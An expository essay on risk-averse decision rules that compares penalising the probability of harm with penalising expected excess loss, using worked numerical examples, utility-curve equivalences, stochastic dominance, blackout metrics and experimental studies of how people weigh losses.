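# Penalising the chance of harm or the size of harm in risk-averse decisions

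## Two ways to measure harm

A risk-averse decision rule ranks options with uncertain outcomes and accepts a lower average outcome in return for less danger. Many such rules score an option by subtracting a penalty for harm from its average outcome. The penalty can depend on how likely the option is to do harm or on how much harm it does on average. These two penalties can produce opposite rankings of the same options, so anyone who writes or follows such a rule needs to know which one it uses.

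The word "risk" is used for both measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), its oldest quantitative meaning is the probability of an unwanted event, such as a 50% risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life. The other meaning is that probability multiplied by a measure of severity, such as the number of deaths. This second meaning entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other.

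### Averages, caution and penalties

Suppose a number X, such as an amount of money or years of life, describes how an option turns out, with larger numbers better. The option's mean, or expected value, is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with an even chance of €100 or nothing has a mean of €50. Someone who thinks the ticket is worth only €30 is risk-averse, and the uncertainty lowers the ticket's value to that person by €20.

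Economists usually explain the gap with a curve. Each extra euro adds less utility than the one before, so a gamble has less average utility than its mean would have if it came for certain. Penalty rules take a shorter route. They leave the outcome in its own units and subtract something:

score = mean − (penalty rate) × (measure of risk)

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, explain that this form is attractive because it reduces each option to two numbers and makes the trade-off between them easy to see. They also point out that no rule of this kind can express every risk-averse preference, and that using some common measures of risk can lead to inferior choices.

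The form turns up in many places. Slumbers, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making*, apply it to players in a game, who face danger from their opponents' moves as well as from chance. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to treatments and other repeated decisions, and they write down one version that penalises the chance of harm and another that penalises its size. (A rule can also put a ceiling on either measure instead of charging for it.)

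### Benchmark, harm probability and expected excess loss

Both measures need a benchmark, t, below which an outcome counts as harm. For a money gamble the natural benchmark is zero, but Slumbers and colleagues list the historical average reward, the reward from playing at random and the risk-free rate of return as other candidates. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, assume a default level of utility for each person and, roughly, measure harm as the shortfall below it. Li and colleagues use the outcome that another action would have produced. In the rest of this discussion, t is a fixed number.

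Harm probability is the chance that the outcome falls below the benchmark:

P(X < t)

Harm probability does not depend on how far an outcome falls below the line. An outcome one cent below it adds as much as a ruinous outcome with the same chance.

Excess loss is the distance by which an outcome falls short of the benchmark, with zero for any outcome that does not fall short. In symbols it is max(t − X, 0). Expected excess loss is its average over all cases, harmless ones included:

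E[max(t − X, 0)]

The two measures have a simple relation. Split the cases into those with harm and those without. The harmless cases add nothing to expected excess loss, so only the harmful ones matter, and together they contribute their total probability times their average shortfall:

E[max(t − X, 0)] = P(X < t) × E[t − X | X < t]

Expected excess loss equals the probability of harm times its average severity when it occurs. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove this for any outcome with a finite mean. A penalty on expected excess loss therefore already penalises the chance of harm, because halving the probability of every harm halves the penalty. The two rules differ only in whether severity also counts.

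Both measures belong to a family used in finance called partial moments. The partial moment of order n is the average of excess loss raised to the power n, a definition that *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020) traces to Peter Fishburn. At order 1 it is expected excess loss. At order 0, every positive excess loss counts as 1, whatever its size, and harmless cases count as 0, so the average is the probability of harm. *Dynamic Mean-LPM and Mean-CVaR Portfolio Optimization in Continuous-time* (2014) links order 0 to the economist A. D. Roy's "safety-first" rule, and order 2, which squares the excess losses, to semivariance. The orders are easy to confuse. Slumbers and colleagues describe their partial moment, for any order, as a measure of "how often" rewards fall below the threshold, which is true only at order 0.

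### Two options with the same mean

Take a benchmark of zero and two options. Option A loses 1 with a 20% chance and otherwise gains 10. Option B loses 100 with a 2% chance and otherwise gains 10. Their means are equal:

A: 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 1 = 7.8

B: 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Harm probability | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Average severity when harm occurs | 1 | 100 |
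| Expected excess loss | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Harm is ten times as likely under A, and expected excess loss is ten times as large under B.

Suppose a rule subtracts a harm charge b for each unit of harm probability. With b set at 10, A scores 7.8 − 2 = 5.8 and B scores 7.8 − 0.2 = 7.6, so B wins. Suppose the rule instead subtracts expected excess loss multiplied by a loss weight β. With β set at 1, A scores 7.6 and B scores 5.8, so A wins. The scores swap exactly only because of the values chosen for b and β. But because the means are equal, any positive harm charge puts B ahead and any positive loss weight puts A ahead. Making either rule more or less cautious therefore will not make the two agree.

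If a hundred people each receive option A independently, on average twenty of them will lose 1 each. Under option B, on average two will lose 100 each. Someone who wants the fewest victims will choose B, while someone who wants the least total damage will choose A, and neither seems to have miscalculated.

The reversal occurs only if B's harm is more than ten times as severe as A's, because A's harm is ten times as likely. Here B's harm is a hundred times as severe. If B's bad outcome were a loss of 5, its expected excess loss would be 0.1, and B would look safer than A on both measures.

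The comparison also depends on the benchmark. If losses of up to 5 are only a nuisance, the benchmark can be set at −5. A then cannot do harm, while B still has a harm probability of 0.02 and an expected excess loss of 0.02 × 95 = 1.9, so both measures favour A. If the benchmark is 10 instead, A still has the higher harm probability, but the expected excess losses are equal, at 2.2 each. The two measures contradict each other only for benchmarks above −1 and below 10. Zero is the obvious benchmark for a gamble over money, but in other settings the choice of benchmark may determine which option is preferred.

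### Three quantities that are easy to confuse with these

Variance is the classic measure of risk in finance, and Harry Markowitz used it in his 1952 portfolio theory. It is the average squared distance of the outcome from its mean, so it rises with unusually good results as well as bad ones. Suppose an option C gains 3 with a 90% chance and 51 with a 10% chance. Its mean is again 7.8. It never loses anything, so its harm probability and expected excess loss are both zero. Yet its variance is about 207, against about 19 for A, so a rule that penalised variance would prefer A, even though only A can do harm. Slumbers and colleagues object to variance because an investor has no reason to avoid large profits. Markowitz also saw the problem, and by 1959 he had suggested semivariance, which squares only the deviations on the bad side.

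Expected excess loss is the probability of harm multiplied by the average severity when harm occurs, so average severity alone is a poor substitute for it. Insurers have to keep the two apart because of deductibles. If a policy covers only the part of a loss above a deductible d, the insurer can average its payments over all losses, counting those below d as zero, or only over the losses that lead to a payment. *Modeling Claim Severity*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, defines a separate variable for each. (Actuaries may use "excess loss variable" for the one that leaves out the zeros.) Averaging only over harmful cases ignores how often harm happens, so the average can fall when an option gets worse. For example, option B gets worse if 20 percentage points of its chance of gaining 10 become a chance of losing 1. Harm probability rises from 0.02 to 0.22 and expected excess loss from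 2.0 to 2.2, but average severity when harm occurs falls from 100 to 10 because most of the possible harm is now small. A rule that penalised average severity would rank the worsened option higher whenever the penalty was heavy enough to outweigh the drop in the mean.

Without the zero floor, good outcomes cancel bad ones. With a benchmark of zero, the average of t − X is −7.8 for both A and B, which is only the mean with its sign reversed. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found this flaw in standard practice for systems in which several automated controllers share a safety limit, such as buildings that share a power network with a voltage limit. The usual penalty is the average of a function that is positive when the system breaks the limit and negative when it has room to spare. A comfortable margin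 at one moment can therefore offset a violation at another, so the average gives no practical guarantee of safety. Tabas and colleagues propose two alternatives, which correspond to harm probability and expected excess loss. The first is a penalty of 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, which controls the probability of violations. The second is a penalty equal to the size of the violation, with a floor at zero, which controls their expected severity.

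### Blackouts by number and by size

Electricity planners routinely use both kinds of measure. A shortfall occurs when a grid cannot supply all the power its customers demand. Planners traditionally estimate how many events, days or hours of shortfall to expect. Stenclik, Stephen and colleagues point out in *Beyond Expected Values Evolving Metrics for Resource Adequacy Assessment* that these counts treat shortfalls as "binary events". The alternative is expected unserved energy, the average amount of electricity that customers wanted but did not get. This is an expected excess loss, measured in megawatt-hours.

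Their comparison of two real blackouts shows how much the measures can differ. California in August 2020 had two shortfall events, which left 2,700 megawatt-hours unserved. Texas in February 2021 had one event, which left 990,000 unserved. California therefore did twice as badly by number of events, even though Texas had more than 360 times as much unserved energy. The parallel with A and B is loose, because these are tallies of what happened and not probabilities. It also depends on what one counts. Texas did worse by number of days, with four days of shortfall according to Stenclik and colleagues, or three according to Stenclik in *Beyond 1-day-in-10-Years*, against California's two. Texas also did worse by number of hours, 71 to 6. The measures rank the two blackouts in opposite order only when a single event can be of any length.

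Stenclik and colleagues would put more weight on unserved energy, but they do not want planners to rely on it alone, because very different patterns can produce the same total. Similarly, option B above has an expected excess loss of 2.0, the same as an option that loses 4 half the time. Stenclik and colleagues add that the traditional day and hour counts are still closely correlated with unserved energy in most regions, but they expect the correlation to weaken as grids come to depend on wind, solar and batteries.

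### When the two measures must agree

If every harm has the same size s, the choice of measure does not affect the ranking. Expected excess loss is then s times harm probability for every option, so a loss weight of β has the same effect as a harm charge of βs.

Yes/no outcomes are the main example. If a patient's recovery scores 1, failure to recover scores 0, and the benchmark is 1, then every harm is a shortfall of 1, so the chance of harm equals the expected amount of harm. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) defines its "harm rate" as a probability and considers only yes/no outcomes, which it describes as the setting researchers have studied most. Leaving out severity loses no information in that setting. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar simplification in work by Heidari and others on government policies, where anyone who suffers harm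 suffers one unit of it. The total expected harm of a policy is then the sum of each person's chance of harm, p₁ + … + pₙ.

Sometimes, though, harms look the same only because of how they were recorded. If a trial records only whether each patient had a serious side effect, a week in hospital and a permanent disability get the same score. The two measures will agree perfectly on such data because it doesn't include how severe each side effect was.

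The two measures also agree when harms differ in size, as long as average severity when harm occurs is the same for every option. If outcomes follow a bell curve and two options have the same mean, above the benchmark, the one with the wider spread is worse on both measures. Agreement is not guaranteed when the means differ. Li and colleagues derive formulas for both measures under a bell curve. With a benchmark of zero, an option with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a harm probability of about 0.16 and an expected excess loss of about 0.08. An option with mean 15 and standard deviation 10 has a harm probability of about 0.07 and an expected excess loss of about 0.29. So the measures can rank two options in opposite orders even when neither involves a rare disaster like the one in B.

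## The preferences behind each penalty

Each of the two penalties implies a utility curve, which economists use to explain caution, although a penalty rule appears not to need one. The two curves have very different shapes. They show how each rule treats someone who already faces a loss, and they explain why the two penalties rank options A and B in opposite orders.

### A jump and a kink

Because harm probability is the average of 1 for each harmful outcome and 0 for any other, subtracting b times it from the mean gives the same score as taking b off each harmful outcome first and averaging afterwards:

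mean − b × P(X < t) = E[u(X)]

where u(x) = x if x ≥ t, and u(x) = x − b if x < t

So the rule ranks options by expected utility, the average of u over the possible outcomes. The graph of u is a straight line that drops by b just below the benchmark and then carries on at the same slope. The same step works for expected excess loss:

mean − β × E[max(t − X, 0)] = E[v(X)]

where v(x) = x if x ≥ t, and v(x) = x − β(t − x) if x < t

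This graph is continuous, with a kink at the benchmark. Each unit lost reduces utility by one unit above the benchmark and by 1 + β units below it.

Options A and B show the difference. With a benchmark of zero and b at 10, the jump gives losing 1 a utility of −11 and losing 100 a utility of −110, so losing 100 is only ten times as bad. Averaging with these utilities gives A and B the same scores as before. With β at 1, the kink gives the two losses utilities of −2 and −200, so losing 100 is a hundred times as bad.

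Both equivalences are decades old. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, takes the equivalence for the jump from Markowitz, who proved a stronger result. If an investor judges portfolios only by expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and accepts the axioms of expected utility (roughly, consistency requirements on choices between gambles), the investor must rank portfolios by expected wealth minus a fixed multiple of the probability of ruin. Chow (2025), in *Risk Measures and Portfolio Choices for Gain-Loss Dependent Objectives*, credits the equivalence for the kink to a 1978 paper by the economist Vijay Bawa, which covers partial moments of orders 1 and 2.

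Markowitz's result applies to a penalty on the probability of harm, not to a fixed limit on it. A chance constraint excludes every option whose probability of harm exceeds the limit, however good its average outcome. Arzac points out that this contradicts the axioms of expected utility, so no utility function can reproduce it.

Psychologists came to the jump by another route, through the idea that people have an aspiration level and care whether they reach it. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, add the overall probabilities of success and failure to an ordinary expected utility model and prove that the result is equivalent to expected utility with a discontinuous utility function. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, writes their model as

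value = average utility + (success weight) × P(success) − (failure weight) × P(failure)

The harm charge is the simplest case, in which utility is a straight line apart from the jump. If no outcome lands exactly on the aspiration level, the chance of success is one minus the chance of failure, so only the sum of the two weights affects the ranking, and this sum corresponds to b. Someone who longs to succeed and someone who dreads failing will make the same choices between such gambles, so we cannot infer the motive from the choices.

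### A sure loss against a coin toss

Fishburn's 1977 model combines the mean with a partial moment of any order n. In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) explain how n reflects a person's preferences. An order below 1 suits someone who mainly wants to avoid missing the target and cares less about the size of the miss, while an order above 1 suits someone who regards small misses as fairly harmless compared with large ones.

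Fishburn showed that the order, n, also determines the person's attitude to risk below the target. If n is less than 1, the utility curve there is convex, so each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before, and the person would rather gamble than accept a certain loss equal to the gamble's average loss. If n is greater than 1, each further unit hurts more, and the person prefers the certain loss.

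To see the change, compare a sure loss of 1 with a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 2, using a benchmark of 0. Both have a mean of −1, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty. The partial moment of order n is 1 for the sure loss and 2ⁿ/2 for the toss.

| Order of partial moment | Sure loss of 1 | Coin toss between 0 and a loss of 2 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (harm probability) | 1 | 0.5 | Coin toss |
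| 1 (expected excess loss) | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Sure loss |

A penalty on harm probability can therefore favour a gamble even when the gamble is worse on average. With b at 10, a sure loss of 1 scores −1 − 10 = −11, while a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 11 scores −5.5 − 5 = −10.5. Someone following this rule would accept an average loss of 5.5 to avoid a certain loss of 1.

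When a gamble could end on either side of the benchmark, its ranking against a sure payment of its mean depends on where that mean lies. If the mean is below the benchmark, the sure payment incurs the full charge and the gamble only part of it, so the gamble ranks higher. If the mean is at or above the benchmark, only the gamble incurs a charge, so the sure payment ranks higher. The rule is therefore risk-averse for people who are safe and risk-seeking for people who are already in trouble, and a larger b strengthens both tendencies.

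Markowitz considered this a limitation of the jump. Arzac disagreed, arguing that someone trying to reach a minimum subsistence level may do better by taking a risk than by doing nothing, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors. That defence seems fair when outcomes get sharply worse below the benchmark, as with bankruptcy or hunger. It is much weaker when the benchmark is an arbitrary figure such as last year's average, because an extra loss matters as much below it as above it.

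The penalty on expected excess loss neither rewards nor discourages gambling among losses. It gives the same score to a certain loss of 1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million. The rule is still risk-averse about gambles that straddle the benchmark, so it rejects an even chance of winning or losing 1. Its neutrality among losses may suit an insurer with thousands of separate policies, but a household would find it hard to accept, because losing a million would mean ruin and losing 1,000 might not.

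Order 2 removes the neutrality. Option B and an option that loses 4 half the time both have an expected excess loss of 2.0, but squaring the losses before averaging gives 200 for B and 8 for the other option. Small harms therefore count for very little. One loss of 10 counts for as much as a hundred losses of 1, and anyone who adopts the rule has to be willing to defend that weighting.

### Comparing options at every benchmark

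All of this depends on one chosen benchmark. Someone who distrusts that benchmark can compare two options at every possible benchmark and see whether one is always at least as good.

Option X has first-order stochastic dominance over option Y if X's harm probability is never higher than Y's, wherever the benchmark is set, and is lower for at least one benchmark. As Ogryczak and Ruszczyński explain, X is then the better choice under every model that favours larger outcomes, however risk-averse or risk-seeking. Second-order stochastic dominance makes the same comparison using expected excess loss instead of harm probability. This condition is easier to meet, but it shows that X is better only for people who are risk-averse and prefer larger outcomes.

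First-order dominance implies second-order dominance because the expected excess loss at a benchmark t equals the area under the curve of harm probabilities at all benchmarks below t. An outcome that falls 5 short of t also misses every lower benchmark within those 5 units, so it counts toward the harm probability at each of them. A loss weight therefore amounts to a tiny harm charge at every level below the benchmark, which produces a kink at the benchmark instead of one large step.

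Neither option A nor option B dominates on harm probability. When the benchmark is between −100 and −1, only B can do harm, but when it is between −1 and 10, harm is ten times as likely under A. Expected excess loss is smaller for A at every benchmark between −100 and 10, and the same for both options at all other benchmarks. So A has second-order dominance over B, and no risk-averse person who maximises expected utility would prefer B.

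Option B can be built from option A by replacing A's loss of 1 with a gamble that has a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of gaining 10. The gamble is fair because its mean is −1, the same as the loss it replaces. The probability of losing 100 is then 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, and every other outcome is a gain of 10, which gives B. Choosing B over A therefore means accepting a fair gamble in place of every small loss. This is a less obvious form of the coin toss, and a harm charge favours it for the same reason.

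Someone who chooses B to limit the number of victims therefore cannot call the choice risk aversion in the economist's sense. They need a different justification, for example that the wrongness of harming a person does not grow in proportion to the damage.

The harm charge respects first-order dominance because its utility function always rises with the outcome. The loss weight also respects second-order dominance, because the slope of its utility function never increases as outcomes improve. Dominance leaves many choices undecided, though. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński note that an option cannot have even second-order dominance over another with a higher mean. Neither kind of dominance can therefore favour the safer option in the usual dilemma, where it has a lower mean than the riskier one.

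### Which shape people's choices show

Laughhunn and colleagues first offered managers from 53 firms in the United States, Canada and Europe a choice between a sure loss of $10 and a coin toss that would lose them either $20 or nothing. They then varied the odds until each manager was indifferent between the options, which let them calculate the order n that fitted that manager's answers. Of the 224 managers who gave usable answers, 158 (71%) had an average order below 1, so they were risk-seeking among losses. Only 55 had an order of about 0.25 or less, which is close to caring about the chance of loss alone, so the size of a loss still mattered to most of the risk-seekers.

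For one group of 75 managers, the researchers multiplied the stakes and included a $20 million loss that could bankrupt the company. The managers now chose between losing $10 million for certain and an even chance of losing $20 million or nothing. Of the 75, 34 had been risk-averse when the losses were survivable, and 48 were when bankruptcy was possible. An order above 1 would explain this, but so would a harm charge with its benchmark at bankruptcy instead of zero, since only the gamble could bankrupt the company. The managers may have had more than one benchmark in mind. Their choices were also hypothetical.

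Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, uses a continuous curve to predict that people will gamble to escape a loss, so such gambling does not prove that utility jumps. The curve is steeper for losses than for gains and flattens out in both directions, so the second $10 lost hurts less than the first.

Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, show how to tell the two penalties apart. A person has "failure avoidance" if they will gamble for any success, however slight, when failure is likely enough. A person has "success attachment" if they will gamble to escape any failure, however slight. They prove that the two attitudes can coexist only if utility jumps at the threshold. Prospect theory's curve produces only failure avoidance. A harm charge produces both attitudes, and a loss weight produces neither, because it never makes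 a gamble more attractive than getting its mean outcome for certain. A strong reaction to very small differences across the threshold is therefore the evidence of a jump.

Zeisberger tested for that reaction in six experiments with students in Switzerland and the Netherlands. In the first, 141 students chose between two lotteries, each with four equally likely outcomes. Zeisberger calls the lotteries LOW and HIGH after their chances of a loss. The students started with €50, and one in twenty received their result in real money. In two further choices, the large outcomes stayed the same but the small ones were shifted so that both lotteries had the same chance of a loss.

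| LOW | HIGH | Chance of loss | Share choosing LOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 25% against 75% | 68.8% |
| −45, −1, −0.50, +52 | −40, −6, −2, +56 | 75% in both | 41.8% |
| −45, +2, +6, +52 | −40, +0.50, +1, +56 | 25% in both | 51.1% |

In the first row, the two measures favour different options. HIGH has the higher mean, about 3.63 against 2.13, and the smaller expected excess loss, about 10.4 against 11.3. It also has second-order dominance over LOW, because the outcomes are equally likely and the totals of the worst one, two, three and four are all higher for HIGH (−40, −41, −41.5 and 14.5) than for LOW (−45, −44.5, −43.5 and 8.5). So no risk-averse utility curve or loss weight can explain why the majority chose LOW, but a harm charge of more than €3 can.

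The other two rows make the result harder to explain away. In both, HIGH's mean exceeds LOW's by only about 0.63, down from 1.50 in the first row. That should have made LOW more popular, but LOW's share fell by 27 and 18 percentage points. A prospect theory curve that flattened sharply enough could account for the choices in the first row, but Zeisberger notes that it would also favour LOW in the second, where most students chose HIGH.

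The pattern held, with varying strength, when the task changed. Among 47 students who made the choice 50 times with similar but smaller stakes, LOW's share was 74.3% in the first ten rounds and 72.9% in the last ten. Another 54 students had to discover the outcomes by playing, and they moved from an even split to 61.8% for LOW, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a different design, 74 students saw only one of the two lotteries and chose how much of their money to invest in it. Over the last ten rounds, those with LOW invested 67.8% on average and those with HIGH 38.5%.

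Part of this may be a mistake rather than a preference. A week later, Zeisberger asked the students in the investment task how much they would expect to have if they had invested everything in all 25 rounds. The median answers were 24.5 francs for LOW and 23.0 for HIGH, while the correct figures were 22.0 and 29.9. Many students apparently believed that the lottery with fewer losses also paid more. When Zeisberger repeated the task with a new group and gave them charts and the average return, the gap in investment was about 20 percentage points instead of 29. There is a case for building people's preferences about risk into a decision rule, but not their errors.

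In two experiments, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, found no evidence of the jump that an aspiration level at zero should produce. They varied the complexity of the lotteries by changing the number of outcomes and using round or awkward probabilities. Complexity might matter because people faced with many numbers may fall back on counting losses, but the result was the same for simple and complex lotteries. The combined results fitted prospect theory, though Diecidue and colleagues say they would also fit a population in which people have different aspiration levels.

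Different aspiration levels cannot easily reconcile the two studies. In the first choice in the table, LOW has the lower chance of falling short only if the benchmark is within about a euro of zero. If people's benchmarks were widely scattered, few of them would have had this reason to choose LOW. A difference in method may be a better explanation. According to Zeisberger, the 2015 study asked people for certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they consider just as good as a lottery. Putting a price on a lottery may draw attention to the amounts, while choosing between two lists of gains and losses makes it easy to count the minus signs. But this can't be the full explanation, because the students in the investment task saw only one lottery.

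The evidence suggests that people judge risk more by the chance of loss than by its size, though their choices are a separate matter. Unser (1998), in *Lower Partial Moments as Measures of Perceived Risk*, asked people to judge the riskiness of eight hypothetical stocks with almost the same variance but different means and shapes. The probability that a stock would end below its starting price (the lower partial moment of order 0) explained their judgements better than any other partial moment. This may be one reason a rule that limits the probability of harm sounds natural to people, even if their choices do not consistently follow it.

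Both penalties also assume that people dislike losses. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, using three representative surveys of American adults, 3,000 in total, with real payments. About half were "loss tolerant", meaning they gave losses less weight than equal gains. In one survey of 1,000 people, 60% accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. That bet loses $1 on average, so with a benchmark of zero, no positive harm charge or loss weight could justify accepting it. A general taste for gambling does not seem to be the reason, because only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90.

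An aspiration level above zero could explain some of these choices. A person who counts anything less than a $5 win as failure is certain to fail by declining the bet but has an even chance of success by taking it. A harm charge of more than $2 would therefore favour the bet. Chapman and colleagues tried other reference points, though in models without a jump, and still found far more loss tolerance than earlier studies had. Loss-tolerant people also reported more gambling and more recent financial shocks, so perhaps a decision rule should not copy their attitude.

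Their comparison with students is also relevant to the experiments on loss probability. Only 28% of the 437 students offered the $10 and $12 bet accepted it, less than half the share among the general public. Zeisberger cites earlier work by Levy and Levy in which fund managers and financial analysts also paid special attention to the chance of losing, so the effect is not limited to students. But students and finance professionals are both unusual, and the 68.8% who chose LOW may be a poor guide to what most adults would do.

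## What the risk-aversion parameter means

Each penalty rule has one number that sets how cautious it is. Li and colleagues call this number β in both versions of their rule and describe it each time as a measure of risk aversion. But β multiplies a probability in one version and an average loss in the other, so a β of 3 in one is not comparable to a β of 3 in the other.

The harm charge b must be in the same units as the outcome, because b × P(harm) is subtracted from the mean and a probability has no units. If outcomes are in pounds, a b of £3 means accepting an average outcome up to 3p lower for each percentage point reduction in the chance of harm. In pence the same b is 300, so an analyst who converts the outcomes to pence but leaves b at 3 makes the penalty a hundredth of what it should be.

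Expected excess loss is already in pounds, so the loss weight β is a pure number and stays the same in pence or dollars.

### Expected gains against expected losses

When the benchmark is zero, β has a simple reading. Let G be the expected gain, which is the average outcome with every loss counted as zero, and let L be the expected excess loss. Every outcome is a gain, a loss or zero, so the mean is G − L, and the score becomes

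G − L − βL = G − (1 + β)L

Doing nothing scores zero. The rule therefore accepts an option when its expected gains exceed 1 + β times its expected losses. A β of 1 demands gains worth twice the losses. Option A, with its 20% chance of losing 1, has expected gains of 8 and expected losses of 0.2, a ratio of 40, so it passes for any β below 39. Option B, with its 2% chance of losing 100, has a ratio of 9.8 to 2, or 4.9, and passes only for β below 3.9. (With another benchmark the same rule holds if gains and losses count from that benchmark and the alternative is getting exactly the benchmark for certain.)

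Finance has a version of this test. Bellini (2019), in *Financial applications of expectiles*, describes a risk measure under which a position is acceptable when expected gains divided by expected losses are at least (1 − α)/α, where α is below one half. This is the loss-weight rule with 1 + β = (1 − α)/α, so a β of 1 corresponds to an α of one third. Bellini compares it with Value at Risk, the loss that is exceeded only with a stated small probability. Under Value at Risk, a position is acceptable when the chance of a loss is at most α, or equivalently when the chance of no loss divided by the chance of a loss is at least (1 − α)/α. Both tests use the same threshold, but Value at Risk applies it to probabilities rather than amounts. *Acceptability maximization* (2020) mentions a related ratio popular among practitioners, the mean divided by the expected loss. This ratio equals G/L − 1, so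 the loss-weight rule requires it to be at least β.

Bellini reports the criticism that the measure depends on the whole range of outcomes, not only the bad ones, so a large enough gain can make up for any loss. If option B's gain rose from 10 to 1,000, B would pass even with β at 400, although its loss of 100 would be just as likely and as large as before. The harm charge has the same feature because it also starts from the mean.

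### How the verdict changes with the stakes

If every outcome of an option becomes k times as large, G and L both grow k-fold. Their ratio does not change, so the decision under the loss weight does not change either. The mean also grows k-fold, but the probability of harm stays the same, so a fixed b matters less as the stakes rise. Switching from pounds to pence has the same arithmetic effect, but b should then be converted to the new unit, whereas it stays the same when the stakes themselves rise.

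A bell curve shows this clearly. Let the gain X be normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and write X = m + sZ, where Z follows the standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the chance that Z falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. X is negative when Z is below −m/s, so

harm probability = Φ(−m/s)

For the expected excess loss, integrate −X over the same cases:

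−∫ (m + sz) φ(z) dz, for z from −∞ to −m/s

The part with m gives −mΦ(−m/s). For the other part, the slope of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so integrating −szφ(z) up to −m/s gives sφ(−m/s). The curve is symmetric, so this equals sφ(m/s), and

expected excess loss = sφ(m/s) − mΦ(−m/s)

Now write r for m/s and take s outside the bracket. The loss-weight score is

s × [r − β(φ(r) − rΦ(−r))]

Since s is positive, it cannot change the sign of the score, so whether the rule accepts the gain depends only on r, the mean divided by the standard deviation.

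Take a gain with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1, and then the same gain at ten times the stakes.

| Gain | Harm probability | Expected excess loss | Score with b = 3 | Score with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.2, deviation 1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.2 − 1.26 = −1.06 | 0.2 − 0.31 = −0.11 |
| Mean 2, deviation 10 | 0.42 | 3.07 | 2 − 1.26 = 0.74 | 2 − 3.07 = −1.07 |

A decision-maker who applies the harm charge rejects the small gamble but accepts the large one, switching once the stakes are a little over six times the original. One who applies the loss weight rejects both.

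For bell-curve gains, a loss weight accepts and rejects exactly the same options as some chance constraint would, because both tests depend only on m/s. With β at 1, a gain passes the loss-weight test if its mean is more than about 0.28 standard deviations above zero. The threshold is 0.55 with β at 3 and 0.90 with β at 9. These thresholds amount to ceilings on harm probability of about 39%, 29% and 18%, which are looser than one might guess from the size of β. The ceiling is also loose in Bellini's figures for an α of 5%, which means a β of 18. A gain passes the Value at Risk test if its mean is at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero, but 1.14 is enough for the test on amounts. With a mean of 1.14 standard deviations, the chance of a loss is nearly 13%.

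It isn't obvious that caution should fade as the stakes grow. Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, describes two imaginary patients. One has an illness that will last at least half a year and can choose between shortening it by 45 days for certain and a 50% chance of shortening it by 100 days. The other is an otherwise healthy octogenarian with a fatal condition, who can choose between 45 more months of good health for certain and a 50% chance of 100 months. Thoma thinks many people would take the certain option in both cases and nobody would call them irrational.

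If the benchmark is the sure outcome, anything less counts as harm, and a loss weight above about 0.22 favours the sure outcome in both cases. A harm charge b of 20 days also favours it for the first patient, since the gamble scores 50 − 10 = 40 days against 45. For the second patient, the gamble's mean is about 152 days higher than the sure outcome and the charge takes off only 10, so the rule favours a gamble that gives an octogenarian an even chance of losing nearly four years of life. To favour the sure outcome here, b would have to be more than 10 months. Most people would surely be at least as careful with the months as with the days, so a fixed b gets this pair of cases the wrong way round.

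The fading does make sense if b stands for something that really is fixed, such as the shame of a failed project or the wrong of injuring somebody at all. (If it stands for a fixed bill, such as a fine, the bill belongs in the outcome and has nothing to do with risk aversion.)

The loss weight does not depend on the size of the stakes, which has also drawn criticism. In *The best gain-loss ratio is a poor performance measure*, Biagini and Pınar (2012) study the best ratio of gains to losses that an investor with uncertain wealth could reach by trading. They accept that the ratio has very good properties as a normative standard, but find that it behaves oddly because it ignores scale. They also find that in most continuous-time models of markets, the best ratio is either infinite or unattainable.

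With β at 1, the rule accepts a coin toss that wins £30 or loses £10, but it also accepts one that wins three houses or loses the only one you have. This is a problem even without a market model. The score also grows in proportion to the stakes, so a bigger version of any accepted gamble always scores higher. In the family of partial moments, a penalty that squares the losses is the first to become stricter as the stakes rise. If outcomes are in pounds, the weight on this penalty is per pound, while b is in pounds and β has no units, so you can predict from the units how each rule will respond to scale.

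### Charging for both

Nothing prevents a rule from using both penalties. The two options then score

A: 7.8 − 0.2b − 0.2β

B: 7.8 − 0.02b − 2β

B's score minus A's is 0.18b − 1.8β. The rule therefore ranks B above A when b is greater than 10β, A above B when b is less than 10β, and the two equally when b = 10β.

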